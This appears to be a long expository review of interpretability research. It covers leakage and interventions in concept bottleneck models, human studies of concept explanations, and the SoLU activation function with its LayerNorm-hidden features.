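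He repeated the intervention experiments on four other concept sets, including a set of animal photographs with only 9 of its 85 concepts and CUB with all 312 of its noisy attributes. L_int made hybrid CBMs and CEMs respond well to corrections. On a scene dataset with 717 classes and about 20 photographs per class, he also switched off 75% of the free units at random during training to stop them from memorizing individual photographs.

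On the animal photographs, however, joint CBMs without free units lost accuracy as concepts were corrected, even though with L_int they were more accurate than independent CBMs before any correction. These models can store extra information only in the concept scores, which corrections overwrite. The original criticism therefore still holds for leakage inside a concept score, while Espinosa Zarlenga's defense works for information that corrections do not overwrite.

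### Why matching proxies do not settle the matter

Espinosa Zarlenga says he uses concept ROC-AUC, label-predictor weights and responses to correction because his opponents use such measures. The hybrid model does as well on them as a model his opponents call interpretable, so he asks why they should not call it interpretable too. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on these measures as proxies for interpretability. But critics also complain that a person who sees the concept scores cannot work out why the model gave its answer, and none of the proxies measures that.

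Concept ROC-AUC measures only the 22 scores, not the 500 free units. The accuracy gap of 25.7 percentage points shows how much those units matter, since it means the hybrid model was right and the independent CBM wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. A user who inspects the 22 scores on such a photograph will probably not find out why the hybrid model was right.

The overlap in weights is better evidence, because five inputs picked at random from 522 would share only about 0.05 inputs on average with a given five. But an input's effect on the answer is its weight multiplied by its value. The concept scores stay between 0 and 1, while the free units have no such limit, so a free unit with values ten times as large can have the same effect with a tenth of the weight. Many small weights can also add up, as the *VLG-CBM* experiments showed.

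The models respond well to correction partly because L_int rewards good answers after correction in training. Espinosa Zarlenga also chose the weight on this loss by how well models responded to corrections on validation data. This is normal practice, and the results do show that models can be built to respond well to correction. But a rising curve shows an average, so corrections can still make the answer worse on some photographs. For CEMs, the alignment leakage that Parisini and colleagues found may also account for some of the improvement.

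Supplying deliberately wrong concept values is a stricter test. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) proposes three interventions for models with free units. One supplies the true concepts, another supplies the concept predictions from a different, randomly chosen image, and the third replaces the contents of the free units. If the concepts are complete and the model relies on them, randomizing the free units should do little damage. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests both correct and incorrect concept values on CUB. CEMs gained less from correct values than another design, LDCBM, and lost less from incorrect ones. This suggests that a CEM's answer depends less on the values a person can change, although the paper treats the result as a measure of responsiveness, not leakage.

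Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make corrections much less effective on data unlike the training data, as he and others had reported in 2025. He counts this among the safety concerns, which he considers legitimate but does not try to answer. This problem matters because people are most likely to need to correct a model on unfamiliar cases.

### Corrections that turn a right answer wrong

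Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues replied directly in October 2026 with *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, in which they ask whether sufficiency and localization guarantee that corrections help. The co-authors include a defender of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga, and a critic, Christopher Banerji, who had worked on the leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues.

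They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average task loss after an oracle corrects the concepts in S, and R_∅ is the average loss with no corrections. The free units keep their values throughout. A positive η(S) means that the corrections made the predictions worse on average. Endpoint harm is the harm after correcting every named concept, and partial harm is the harm after correcting only some of them.

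In a model with one concept and one free unit, correcting the concept to its true value can make the label prediction wrong. Let the label y be 0 or 1, and let ĉ be the model's hard prediction of the concept. The free unit stores z = y XOR ĉ, which is 1 if y and ĉ differ and 0 if they are equal. The label predictor outputs ĉ XOR z, which always equals y. Suppose an oracle then replaces ĉ with the true value c. The table lists the four possible cases when the concept is present (c = 1).

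| Label y | Predicted concept ĉ | Free unit z | Output before correction | Output after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last two rows the model has missed the concept, and correcting the concept makes a right label wrong. The same happens when the concept is absent and the model predicts it. If the model gets the concept wrong on 10% of photographs, all its labels are right before correction and 10% are wrong afterwards. Every correction that changes the concept prediction makes the label wrong, because the free unit's value gives the right label only when combined with the mistaken prediction.

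Such a model can satisfy both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions exactly. Suppose the label equals the concept, and mistakes are equally likely whether the concept is present or absent. The free unit then only marks which predictions are wrong. Sufficiency holds because the true concept already determines the label, so no information is missing. Localization holds because, once z is known, ĉ adds as much information about the label as c would.

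Verghese and colleagues use a related construction to prove that the harm has no upper limit. The label is Y = C + bU, where C is the named concept, U is an unnamed factor and b is a constant greater than 1. C and U are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model's prediction of the concept, Ĉ, is wrong with probability p, and its free unit stores Z = Ĉ XOR U. The label predictor recovers U by computing Ĉ XOR Z.

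Before correction, a mistaken concept shifts the answer by 1, so the average squared error is p. After correction, the label predictor combines the true concept with a free unit that still reflects the wrong one. It therefore infers the wrong value of U, which puts the answer off by b and makes the average squared error b²p. With p = 1% and b = 100, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 100. Localization holds exactly in this construction. Sufficiency falls short by the entropy of a 1% event, about 0.08 of the 1 bit that U contains, and this shortfall approaches zero as p does.

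The "arbitrarily large" error is less alarming than it sounds, because the model gives a wrong answer with probability p both before and after the correction. Only the size of the error grows, because b stretches the scale of the label. For classification, the simpler XOR model is more worrying, since its error rate rises from zero to 10%.

The theorem is also weaker evidence against Espinosa Zarlenga's position than it first appears. He had already written that benign leakage alone cannot guarantee a good response to correction, because the response also depends on the label predictor. L_int would penalize both of these models, since their errors appear as soon as an oracle corrects every concept. The theorem shows that the two conditions cannot certify a model as safe, but it does not refute the training method.

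### Correcting a few concepts at a time

The bigger problem with L_int is that it measures only the endpoint. A model may have a hundred concepts, and a busy user might correct only two or three.

Correcting only some concepts can do harm even without leakage. For example, a model's label might be "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. If the concept encoder gets both concepts wrong in poor light, the mistakes cancel out and the answer is right. Correcting one concept makes the answer wrong, and correcting the other as well makes it right again. L_int would not penalize this model. The model has no free units and its scores can be hard, so it need not leak. Verghese and colleagues likewise note that correcting one concept but not a related one can produce a combination the label predictor never met in training, even when the concept list is complete.

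They first measured partial harm on artificial data with 5 named concepts and between 2 and 15 unnamed ones. They trained 10,500 small hybrid CBMs and tested each with all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders in which a person could make them. Without a special loss, 84% of the orders were harmful. L_int removed the average endpoint harm, but some partial harm remained. Endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders rose as the label depended more on the unnamed concepts, but the worst partial harm did not.

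To reduce partial harm, the team proposes a monotonic intervention loss, L_mono. During training, the procedure corrects a random set of concepts and then one more. If the extra correction raises the task loss on a photograph, the increase becomes a penalty; otherwise the penalty is zero. The penalty can change the free units and the label predictor but not the concept scores, so training cannot lower it by distorting the concept predictions. On the artificial data, adding L_mono to L_int cut the worst partial harm by up to 99.7%, but L_mono alone was less effective than L_int against endpoint harm.

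For the bird experiment, the team drew up 80 lists of 50 attributes that left different amounts of information about the species unexplained. For each list, they trained three hybrid CBMs with 32 free units and tested them with the same 512 random orders of correction. With neither L_int nor L_mono, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198. With L_int, full correction helped slightly, lowering the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful stage. Adding L_mono reduced that share to 51.4% and the worst harm from partial correction from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed near 78% in all three versions.

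In the 91.2% figure, an order counts as harmful if the average loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any intermediate stage. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right species. Most orders were harmful by this standard, but the average damage was tiny. The worst partial harm under L_int, 0.0054, is comparable to lowering the probability of the right species from 50% to 49.7%. However, because the loss is averaged over photographs, a correction that helps most of them and badly hurts a few could still count as harmless.

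Verghese and colleagues took their corrections from CUB's noisy by-instance labels, so some of the "true" values that raised the loss may have been wrong. All the models in these experiments also had free units, so the results cannot separate the harm caused by leakage from harm that would occur even in a strict bottleneck.

L_int also raised the mean squared error of the concept scores from 0.1410 to 0.1558, and adding L_mono lowered it only to 0.1461. Espinosa Zarlenga had found almost no loss of concept quality in his hybrid model, but he measured ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the scores rank the photographs. The scores, which users see as probabilities, can become less accurate without changing that ranking.

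### Updating the free units after a correction

In the XOR model, the correction fails because the free unit z keeps its old value. If z changed to y XOR c, the answer would stay right. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that does update its free units after a correction. For each image, it predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept scores and the free units, including how strongly they vary together. When a person corrects a concept, the model recalculates the expected values of the free units given the new score.

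With one concept and one free unit, correcting the concept score shifts the free unit's expected value by the size of the correction times the covariance of the two, divided by the variance of the concept score. If the covariance is 2, the variance is 4 and the correction raises the score by 3, the free unit moves by 1.5. If the covariance is zero, it does not move. The update therefore helps only as far as the model has learned how its free units depend on its concepts.

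Marcou and colleagues train the model with a version of L_int and test it on CUB with 22 concepts, on the animal photographs with 9, and on both with the full concept lists. They report that it is more accurate than competing concept-based models when concepts are missing, and that corrections still work. They measure correction by the average accuracy as an oracle corrects a growing share of randomly chosen concepts. This average can rise steadily even if correcting concepts in some orders lowers accuracy along the way.

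## Whether concept explanations help people decide

In most of the intervention experiments described so far, an oracle supplied the corrections. A person has to notice that a score is wrong, know the right value and bother to enter it. The person also makes the final decision, and the correction may not change it. For example, a birder who can tell that a shaded belly is red may recognize the tanager without the model's help. To show that a CBM helps people, a study has to compare their decisions with and without it, and preferably also with an ordinary model that gives only an answer.

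### Corrections from real people

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 crowdworkers to supply concept values for CUB photographs. Each worker described two birds, choosing the plausible options in all 28 groups of attributes and giving each a probability. The team then entered these values into CEMs. Some entries corrected a wrong answer, but others turned a right answer wrong, even when the team used a search to choose the most useful concept to enter next. Training the models on uncertain labels reduced the damage but did not remove it. The finding counts partly against CEMs, which Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the paper, designed.

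Workers were often overconfident, but some of the harm may come from the models' training labels, which Collins and colleagues had averaged over each species. A worker who reports that the belly is hidden gives the model a value unlike those it learned from. The team also chose the photographs so that about half were ones the models usually got wrong. Because the workers never saw a model's answer, the experiment tests only the values they supplied, not their decisions.

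In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each used a CBM to help judge whether ten skin images showed melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on 70% of the images. Participants could change its concept scores with sliders, and seven did. Their changes mostly maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept scores, but the model's diagnoses did not improve overall. These seven participants were right 78.6% of the time, and the other five 78.0%. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also had no group working without the model, so it could not show whether the model helped.

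In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with a CBM that recommended moves using concepts such as the total of the player's hand. Showing the concepts along with the recommendation raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Across both models, the gain was just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.042), but on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-tailed one. Changing the concepts brought no significant further gain. In testing, the accurate model had chosen the right move 98.9% of the time, so players would probably have done better by always following it.

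### Emails and sparrows

The largest test of CBMs with people is *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, by Bogani, Debole and colleagues. It reports two studies with 705 participants and 6,959 classifications in total. Participants decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent in one study, and whether a bird was a Le Conte's or a Savannah sparrow in the other. The CBM for each task had six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

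Participants in each study worked under one of four conditions: no support, the model's label only, the label with fixed concepts, or the label with concepts they could switch on and off. Each person classified ten items without feedback. The model was right on eight of the ten (80%). The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
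| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three AI-supported groups did significantly better than the unaided group but did not differ significantly from one another, so most of the gain came with the label alone. The concepts did seem to help on emails that the model got wrong, where people shown fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people shown only the label. Concept explanations are supposed to help in this way, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). The group that could also change the concepts showed no significant advantage over the label-only group on these emails.

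On sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than the unaided group, while the label-only group did not. But neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group, so this result does not show that concepts add anything to a label. Fixed concepts also did not protect people from the model's mistakes this time. On birds the model got wrong, people with fixed concepts did worse than unaided people, although the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058).

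People changed wrongly detected concepts more often than correct ones (22% versus 9% on emails, and 33% versus 5% on sparrows). With every concept corrected, the label predictor classified all 59 sparrows in the test set correctly, compared with the 83% accuracy that people reached when they could change concepts. The perfect score was almost guaranteed because the team had picked concepts whose CUB labels differ between the two species. Correcting every concept would have helped little on emails, since the model was right 92.3% of the time across the full test set with its own concept predictions and about 93% with the true ones. This may be one reason why people were no more accurate on emails where they changed a concept (82%) than on the rest (83%).

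On the sparrow task, people were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they did not. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised their group's accuracy to 86%, barely significantly higher than the label-only group's (p = 0.049). The paper's claim that interactive concepts can beat an ordinary AI label depends largely on this comparison. But the groups compared are no longer randomly assigned, because the analysis leaves out the least engaged people from one group and keeps such people in the other.

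Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole effect, because the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement on emails. Their supplement makes this reply less convincing, because the exclusion did improve results on emails, though by less than on sparrows. It raised the odds of a right answer from 1.98 to 2.69 times those of the unaided group on sparrows, and from 1.65 to 2.04 times on emails.

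Overall trust did not differ significantly between the AI-supported groups in either study. People who had changed at least one concept were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a human novice, but this was one of eight questions. When classifying sparrows, people who could change the concepts were more confident in their answers than unaided people. An exploratory analysis suggests that misdetected concepts can make people reject a correct label. As the number of misdetected concepts rose, people who could not change the concepts tended to reject correct labels more often, but people who could change them did not.

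### What favored and limited the result

Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs are more likely to help when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are easy to identify, and when people interact with them. The first two conditions fit the results. Two of the authors labeled the concepts by hand and initially agreed on 90% of the labels for sparrows and 74% for emails. But the two tasks differed in difficulty, in how clear the concepts were, and in whether they used photographs or text, so the studies cannot show which difference mattered.

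Several design choices favored the CBM. Six concepts and two classes are easy to keep in mind, and the team used only photographs that showed all the relevant body parts. They trained the label predictor independently, so it had learned from the same kind of value that people entered. They also removed senders' addresses from the emails, because a suspicious address would have let people classify an email without the concepts.

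A more serious problem is that only the two concept groups received instructions listing which features point to which class, for example that a striped chest suggests a Savannah sparrow. All groups, including the unaided and label-only ones, saw three example photographs of each species. Part of the concept groups' advantage may therefore come from the list, which would work just as well printed on paper.

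Other choices may have made the CBM look less useful. The model had learned to detect "buff nape" and "brown crown", but the interface called these concepts "warm-colored eyebrow" and "crested head", so anyone correcting them would have been judging different features from the ones the model had learned. In the sparrow study, the team also excluded 38% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and about two-thirds of those failures were in the unaided group. The remaining unaided participants may have been unusually attentive, which would make the benefit of AI support look smaller. Tasks with many classes might give AI support more room to help, but they usually need more concepts.

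### How many concepts people can use

The team limited its models to six concepts partly because of *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which reports a test of how many concepts people can handle. In the study, 125 crowdworkers saw photographs of scenes and explanations of an ordinary scene classifier. Each explanation was a weighted sum of concepts, as in a CBM with a linear label predictor. Participants marked which concepts they saw, and software used their marks to score four possible scenes. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

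| Explanation | Median time per image | Share of present concepts found | Share matching the classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | not applicable | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the highest-scoring scene matched the classifier's answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the true concept values give that answer, so someone who recognized every concept correctly would have scored 100%, and all of the shortfall comes from mistakes in recognizing concepts. Concepts gave participants little advantage over example images, which took less time.

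The team recommends using at most 32 concepts, far below the 112 in a standard CBM for birds. When participants saw how simplicity trades off against correctness, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. The limit therefore reflects people's preferences among a few options. They were already worse at finding concepts when there were 16 than when there were 8.

Concepts can also be harder for a model to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this with normalized average precision, which summarizes how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones. On CUB, the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. This suggests that a model may identify the species without first recognizing the concepts, which fits the evidence of poor grounding.

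The comparison exaggerates the difference. The concept classifiers were linear models built on a general-purpose image network, while the species figure came from a network trained on birds. The 2.3% also sounds worse than it is, because the measure is calculated as if every concept were as rare as one species in 200. If only one bird in 200 had a red belly, a detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of other birds would be right in only about 4% of its detections. Koh and colleagues' CBMs, trained on bird photographs, predicted the by-class concepts well.

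The paper's third warning is that when a method explains a finished network by using a separate set of labeled images, the explanation can depend on which dataset is used. For the same network, the explanation for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with one dataset, but consisted of plaything and road with another. About half of the 123 neurons the team compared also got very different names. This problem does not directly affect a standard CBM, which learns its concepts during training.

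### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four explanation methods, none of them their own, with nearly 1,000 participants. Two of the methods were the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with an explanation but no class name, and chose the correct one only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. They still would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate.

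*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), which proposes its own evaluation method, objects that HIVE asks people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and hides the networks' similarity values. The objection to ratings does not apply to the task of choosing among four predictions. Hiding the values removed information that a user would normally have, but showing them would mainly have revealed which answer the network preferred, and that answer could be wrong. Kim and colleagues also had to simplify the explanations, which is a larger limitation. ProtoTree can take ten decisions to reach an answer, and participants made only the last two.

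Examples may work better than concepts for finding a model's biases. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to identify which attributes of artificial images influenced a model. People who only compared images with the model's predictions did better than people who saw concept-based explanations.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a model's prediction separately from that of its explanation. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a prototype model's prediction, and finally with its explanation as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days with the prediction, and to 14.3 days when the explanation was added. The second improvement was not significant, though ten people are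 too few to rule out a modest benefit. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its answer.

Nicolson and colleagues had adapted the model themselves, which makes the lack of a clear benefit more credible. The effect also varied widely between clinicians, some of whom became less accurate when they saw the explanations. Those who said the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who improved, but nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

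## An activation function meant to give neurons single meanings

Elhage and colleagues tried to make the neurons of language models easier to read by changing one formula inside the network.

The team worked with transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain the neurons in question, then process each token's values separately. The team had already worked out how small attention-only transformers function, but had made little progress on MLP neurons.

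### How SoLU works

An activation function turns the raw value that a neuron receives into the value it passes on. Many transformers use GeLU, which is roughly x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. GeLU treats each neuron separately. A raw value of 1 becomes about 0.85 regardless of the other neurons. The softmax linear unit, SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax:

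SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)

Here x is the list of all raw values in the layer. The softmax of xᵢ is exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ), where the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer. The results are positive and add up to 1, so each neuron keeps a fraction of its raw value, and a large value in one neuron reduces the fraction the others keep. For example, in a layer of four neurons, the raw values (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02).

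Because of this competition, training with SoLU should favor giving important features their own neurons. If the model represents a feature with one strongly active neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), SoLU preserves almost all of it, returning about (3.79, 0, 0, 0). If the model spreads a feature over all four neurons, as in (1, 1, −1, −1), SoLU shrinks it to about (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06).

Four-neuron examples make the protection look stronger than it would be in a real layer. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, a neuron with a raw value of 4 keeps less than 2% of it when all the others are at 0, while a neuron at 12 keeps 98%. Training can produce such large values, but a feature has to be much stronger to keep most of its value in a layer of thousands of neurons than in a layer of four. In the team's larger models, neurons competed only within groups because each layer was too big for one processor.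 Informal experiments suggested the grouping made little difference.

### Why the extra LayerNorm matters

In early experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Larger SoLU models lost more performance. The superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss.

The team then added a LayerNorm after SoLU, hoping to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a layer's values from each value and divides the result by their standard deviation. (It usually also applies a learned scale and shift, which the examples here leave out.) With this change, the performance loss disappeared. From 10 million to 50 billion parameters, the new models did as well as ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. Results on standard language tasks were also similar overall,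 though SoLU models were somewhat better at arithmetic and somewhat worse at trivia questions. Training took less than 1% longer. The team had not tuned any settings for SoLU, so the comparison may slightly understate its performance.

Unfortunately, LayerNorm also undoes some of what SoLU does, as the two earlier examples show.

| Stage | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over four neurons |
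|---|---|---|
| Raw values | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) |
| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

In the right-hand column, the mean after SoLU is 0.19 and every value differs from it by 0.25, so the standard deviation is also 0.25. Dividing the differences by it gives 1 and −1 again. After SoLU, the spread-out feature's vector was about a sixth as long as the other feature's. After LayerNorm, the two vectors are the same length.

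The paper illustrates the suppression with (1, 1, 1, 1), which SoLU turns into four values of 0.25. LayerNorm cannot restore that pattern, because subtracting the mean leaves only zeros. LayerNorm does enlarge any pattern of unequal values, though usually with some distortion, so a network can still use features spread out in unequal values.

LayerNorm also cancels the denominator of the softmax:

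LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Σ exp(xⱼ)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The sum is the same number for every neuron in the layer. Dividing all the values by it divides their mean and standard deviation by it too, so LayerNorm gives the same result with or without the division. For (1, 1, −1, −1), leaving out the division gives about (2.72, 2.72, −0.37, −0.37). Each of these values is 1.54 away from the mean, and LayerNorm again returns (1, 1, −1, −1). (In practice, LayerNorm adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is not perfectly exact.)

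The softmax denominator, which shrinks a neuron's activation when others grow, therefore has no effect on the model's output. It changes only the intermediate values that researchers look at. Elhage and colleagues note that one could train a model with x · exp(x) and switch to SoLU afterwards.

Some pressure to represent features in single neurons remains. The function x · exp(x) turns a raw value of 4 into 218 and a raw value of 1 into only 2.7. One very large value also raises the standard deviation, by which LayerNorm divides all the values. With raw values of (1, 1, −1, −1), the second neuron is 2 above the last two after LayerNorm. With (4, 1, −1, −1), it is only about 0.03 above them. A feature spread across several neurons therefore has much more effect when no single neuron is strongly active.

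This fits Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that SoLU models have two tiers of features. They propose that features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present, and that features spread across neurons come through mainly when no aligned features are present, because LayerNorm then enlarges the activations that SoLU has shrunk. They describe this as smuggling superposition through small activations.

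They also see the drop and recovery in performance as the first real evidence for the superposition hypothesis over its alternatives, though they call it circumstantial. That seems about right. Performance fell when the activation function penalized overlap and recovered when LayerNorm let overlap back in. But LayerNorm may also have helped by stabilizing training, which was the original reason for adding it.

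### Rating 660 neurons

Establishing what a neuron responds to can take a lot of work. Researchers studying image networks had devoted two papers to a handful of neurons that detect curves. Elhage and colleagues wanted to compare hundreds of neurons, so they asked only whether they could see a plausible interpretation of each one at first glance.

The researchers drew 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, from 1 layer to 64. They drew another 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660. Three of the paper's authors, Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, rated the neurons in random order without knowing which model each came from.

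For each neuron, the rater saw about 20 passages that strongly activated it, with the activating tokens highlighted in shades of red. The rater spent one or two minutes looking for a pattern. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The rule could be narrow, such as the word "apple", or broad, such as any phrase about music.

In models of up to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. With 240 neurons of each kind, a gap of 25 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in three, so the test is weak evidence of any gain in the largest model.

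The team did not know why the gain shrank, but they suggested two possible reasons. Larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater cannot recognize in two minutes. The 64-layer model seemed to have such concepts, though the team did not test this by giving raters more time. Alternatively, something about very deep models may weaken SoLU's effect.

The model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. The original explanation does not easily account for this, because the model had no softmax to make its neurons compete. LayerNorm may also favor strongly active neurons, since one large value reduces the influence of the rest. However, the score comes from 60 rated neurons in a single model, so the true figure could be close to that of either of the other models.

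The raters also disagreed about the ordinary neurons. Two of them found roughly 40% interpretable and the third only about 20%, while all three found about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. When they discussed this afterwards, they found that the third rater had been less willing to ignore small activations. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU's advantage may be larger under a stricter definition of interpretability, but they hesitate to draw strong conclusions from the disagreement.

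A less favorable explanation is that the raters saw activations from before the LayerNorm, when SoLU had already shrunk the small ones. A rater who counts small activations against a neuron would therefore tend to prefer SoLU neurons, even if LayerNorm then enlarges those activations before they reach the rest of the network. The cleaner highlighting could also have hinted to raters which model a neuron came from.

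Elhage and colleagues acknowledged at publication that the quick test would sometimes lead raters to miss a real pattern, or to see one that closer study would rule out. The passages also included few examples where a pattern was present but the neuron did not activate. A neuron that responded to only some phrases about music could therefore be mistaken for a general music neuron. The team has since become more pessimistic about the whole measure.

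### Neurons chosen as examples

The paper also describes individual neurons, which the team presents as selected examples from an informal exploration. The best supported is in a one-layer model and responds to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. A neuron in such a small model affects the output almost directly, so the team could use the neuron's weights to see which next tokens it makes more likely. When active, the base64 neuron made fragments of random mixed-case text more likely and common English words less likely. This second check is useful because it does not depend on the passages that activate the neuron.

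Larger models had separate neurons for the same token in different contexts. Three early neurons responded to "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans text, and none responded to the English verb. Other early neurons seemed to assemble words from their pieces, such as one that responded to "ing" at the end of "Trending". In the middle layers, the team found more abstract neurons, including one that responded to numbers only when they were counts of people.

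Some late neurons appeared to do the reverse of the early ones and split words into tokens for output. For example, one responded to "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "stragglers". The team also noticed that a neuron in a small model could correspond to several in a larger one. For instance, a general neuron for hexadecimal numbers seemed to split into separate neurons for individual hexadecimal characters.

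These examples show that some SoLU neurons have recognizable patterns, but not how common such neurons are or how much SoLU contributed. The researchers did not search ordinary models in the same way. They recalled that they had mostly been unable to find such neurons before, especially in early layers, but the months or years of experience they had gained since then could also have helped them find the early-layer neurons. They wrote that they would not defend most of their interpretations with much confidence.

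### Looking at the values after LayerNorm

To test for smuggled features, Elhage and colleagues looked at text that activated neurons at many strengths and compared each neuron's values before and after LayerNorm. After LayerNorm, neurons that had seemed interpretable responded to many more unrelated passages, especially when they were weakly active.

One author then examined a single neuron more systematically, one that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they described parts of the body. He checked whether about a thousand examples from before and after LayerNorm fitted this interpretation. Among weak activations, examples that did not fit were much more common after LayerNorm than before.

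The smuggling hypothesis predicts this result, but the evidence is one person's check of one neuron, and that person knew which examples came from which stage. Elhage and colleagues say the check was informal and could be biased, although they found the effect too striking to dismiss. The arithmetic makes the result plausible, since LayerNorm must enlarge small values when the whole layer is weakly active, but it does not show how much of a model's performance depends on the hidden features.

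Elhage and colleagues reported among their key results that SoLU may hide some features, and warned that looking only at SoLU activations could "create a false sense that one understands all the features". They suspected that the hidden features were essential to the model's performance and even harder to study than in an ordinary network. They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand more features than before.

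They also acknowledged that they had tested only one transformer design on one dataset, so the gain might depend on their other choices. Even if every neuron were easy to read, a large model has millions of them, and people would need a way to combine the descriptions into an account of the whole model.

"Softmax Linear Units" concludes most broadly that a change of architecture can greatly improve interpretability without reducing performance. The evidence for these two effects together is weaker than the evidence for each separately. SoLU alone seemed to make neurons clearer but reduced performance. Adding LayerNorm restored performance, but perhaps by letting the model keep many of its features where the raters did not look.

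### How others received and used SoLU

Some early readers were more worried than the team. One feared that efforts to make networks interpretable might favor networks that only look simple and do their important computation elsewhere. A person who trusted SoLU's visible neurons could be misled in much the same way, though SoLU is not evidence of deliberate concealment. Another reader argued from the superposition hypothesis that giving neurons single meanings must reduce performance if model size stays fixed. There was also a request to repeat the rating with more people.

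Neel Nanda, a co-author of the SoLU paper, later wrote in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* that the activation function makes neurons "somewhat more interpretable". He recommends the paper mainly for its explanation of superposition and its examples of what neurons do.

Nanda also trained small SoLU and GeLU models, which Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested independently in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*. The two kinds of model perform about equally well, and the researchers asked whether they also represent text equally well internally. They connected the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and trained only a linear layer between them. If the early half has computed what the later half needs, in a form that a linear layer can translate, the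 combined model should still predict text well.

Brown and colleagues used models with three and four layers. At every connection point, feeding a SoLU model's values into a GeLU model did more damage than the reverse. They suggest that SoLU reduces how much useful information the hidden layers can hold. If so, the two designs are less alike than their similar performance implies.

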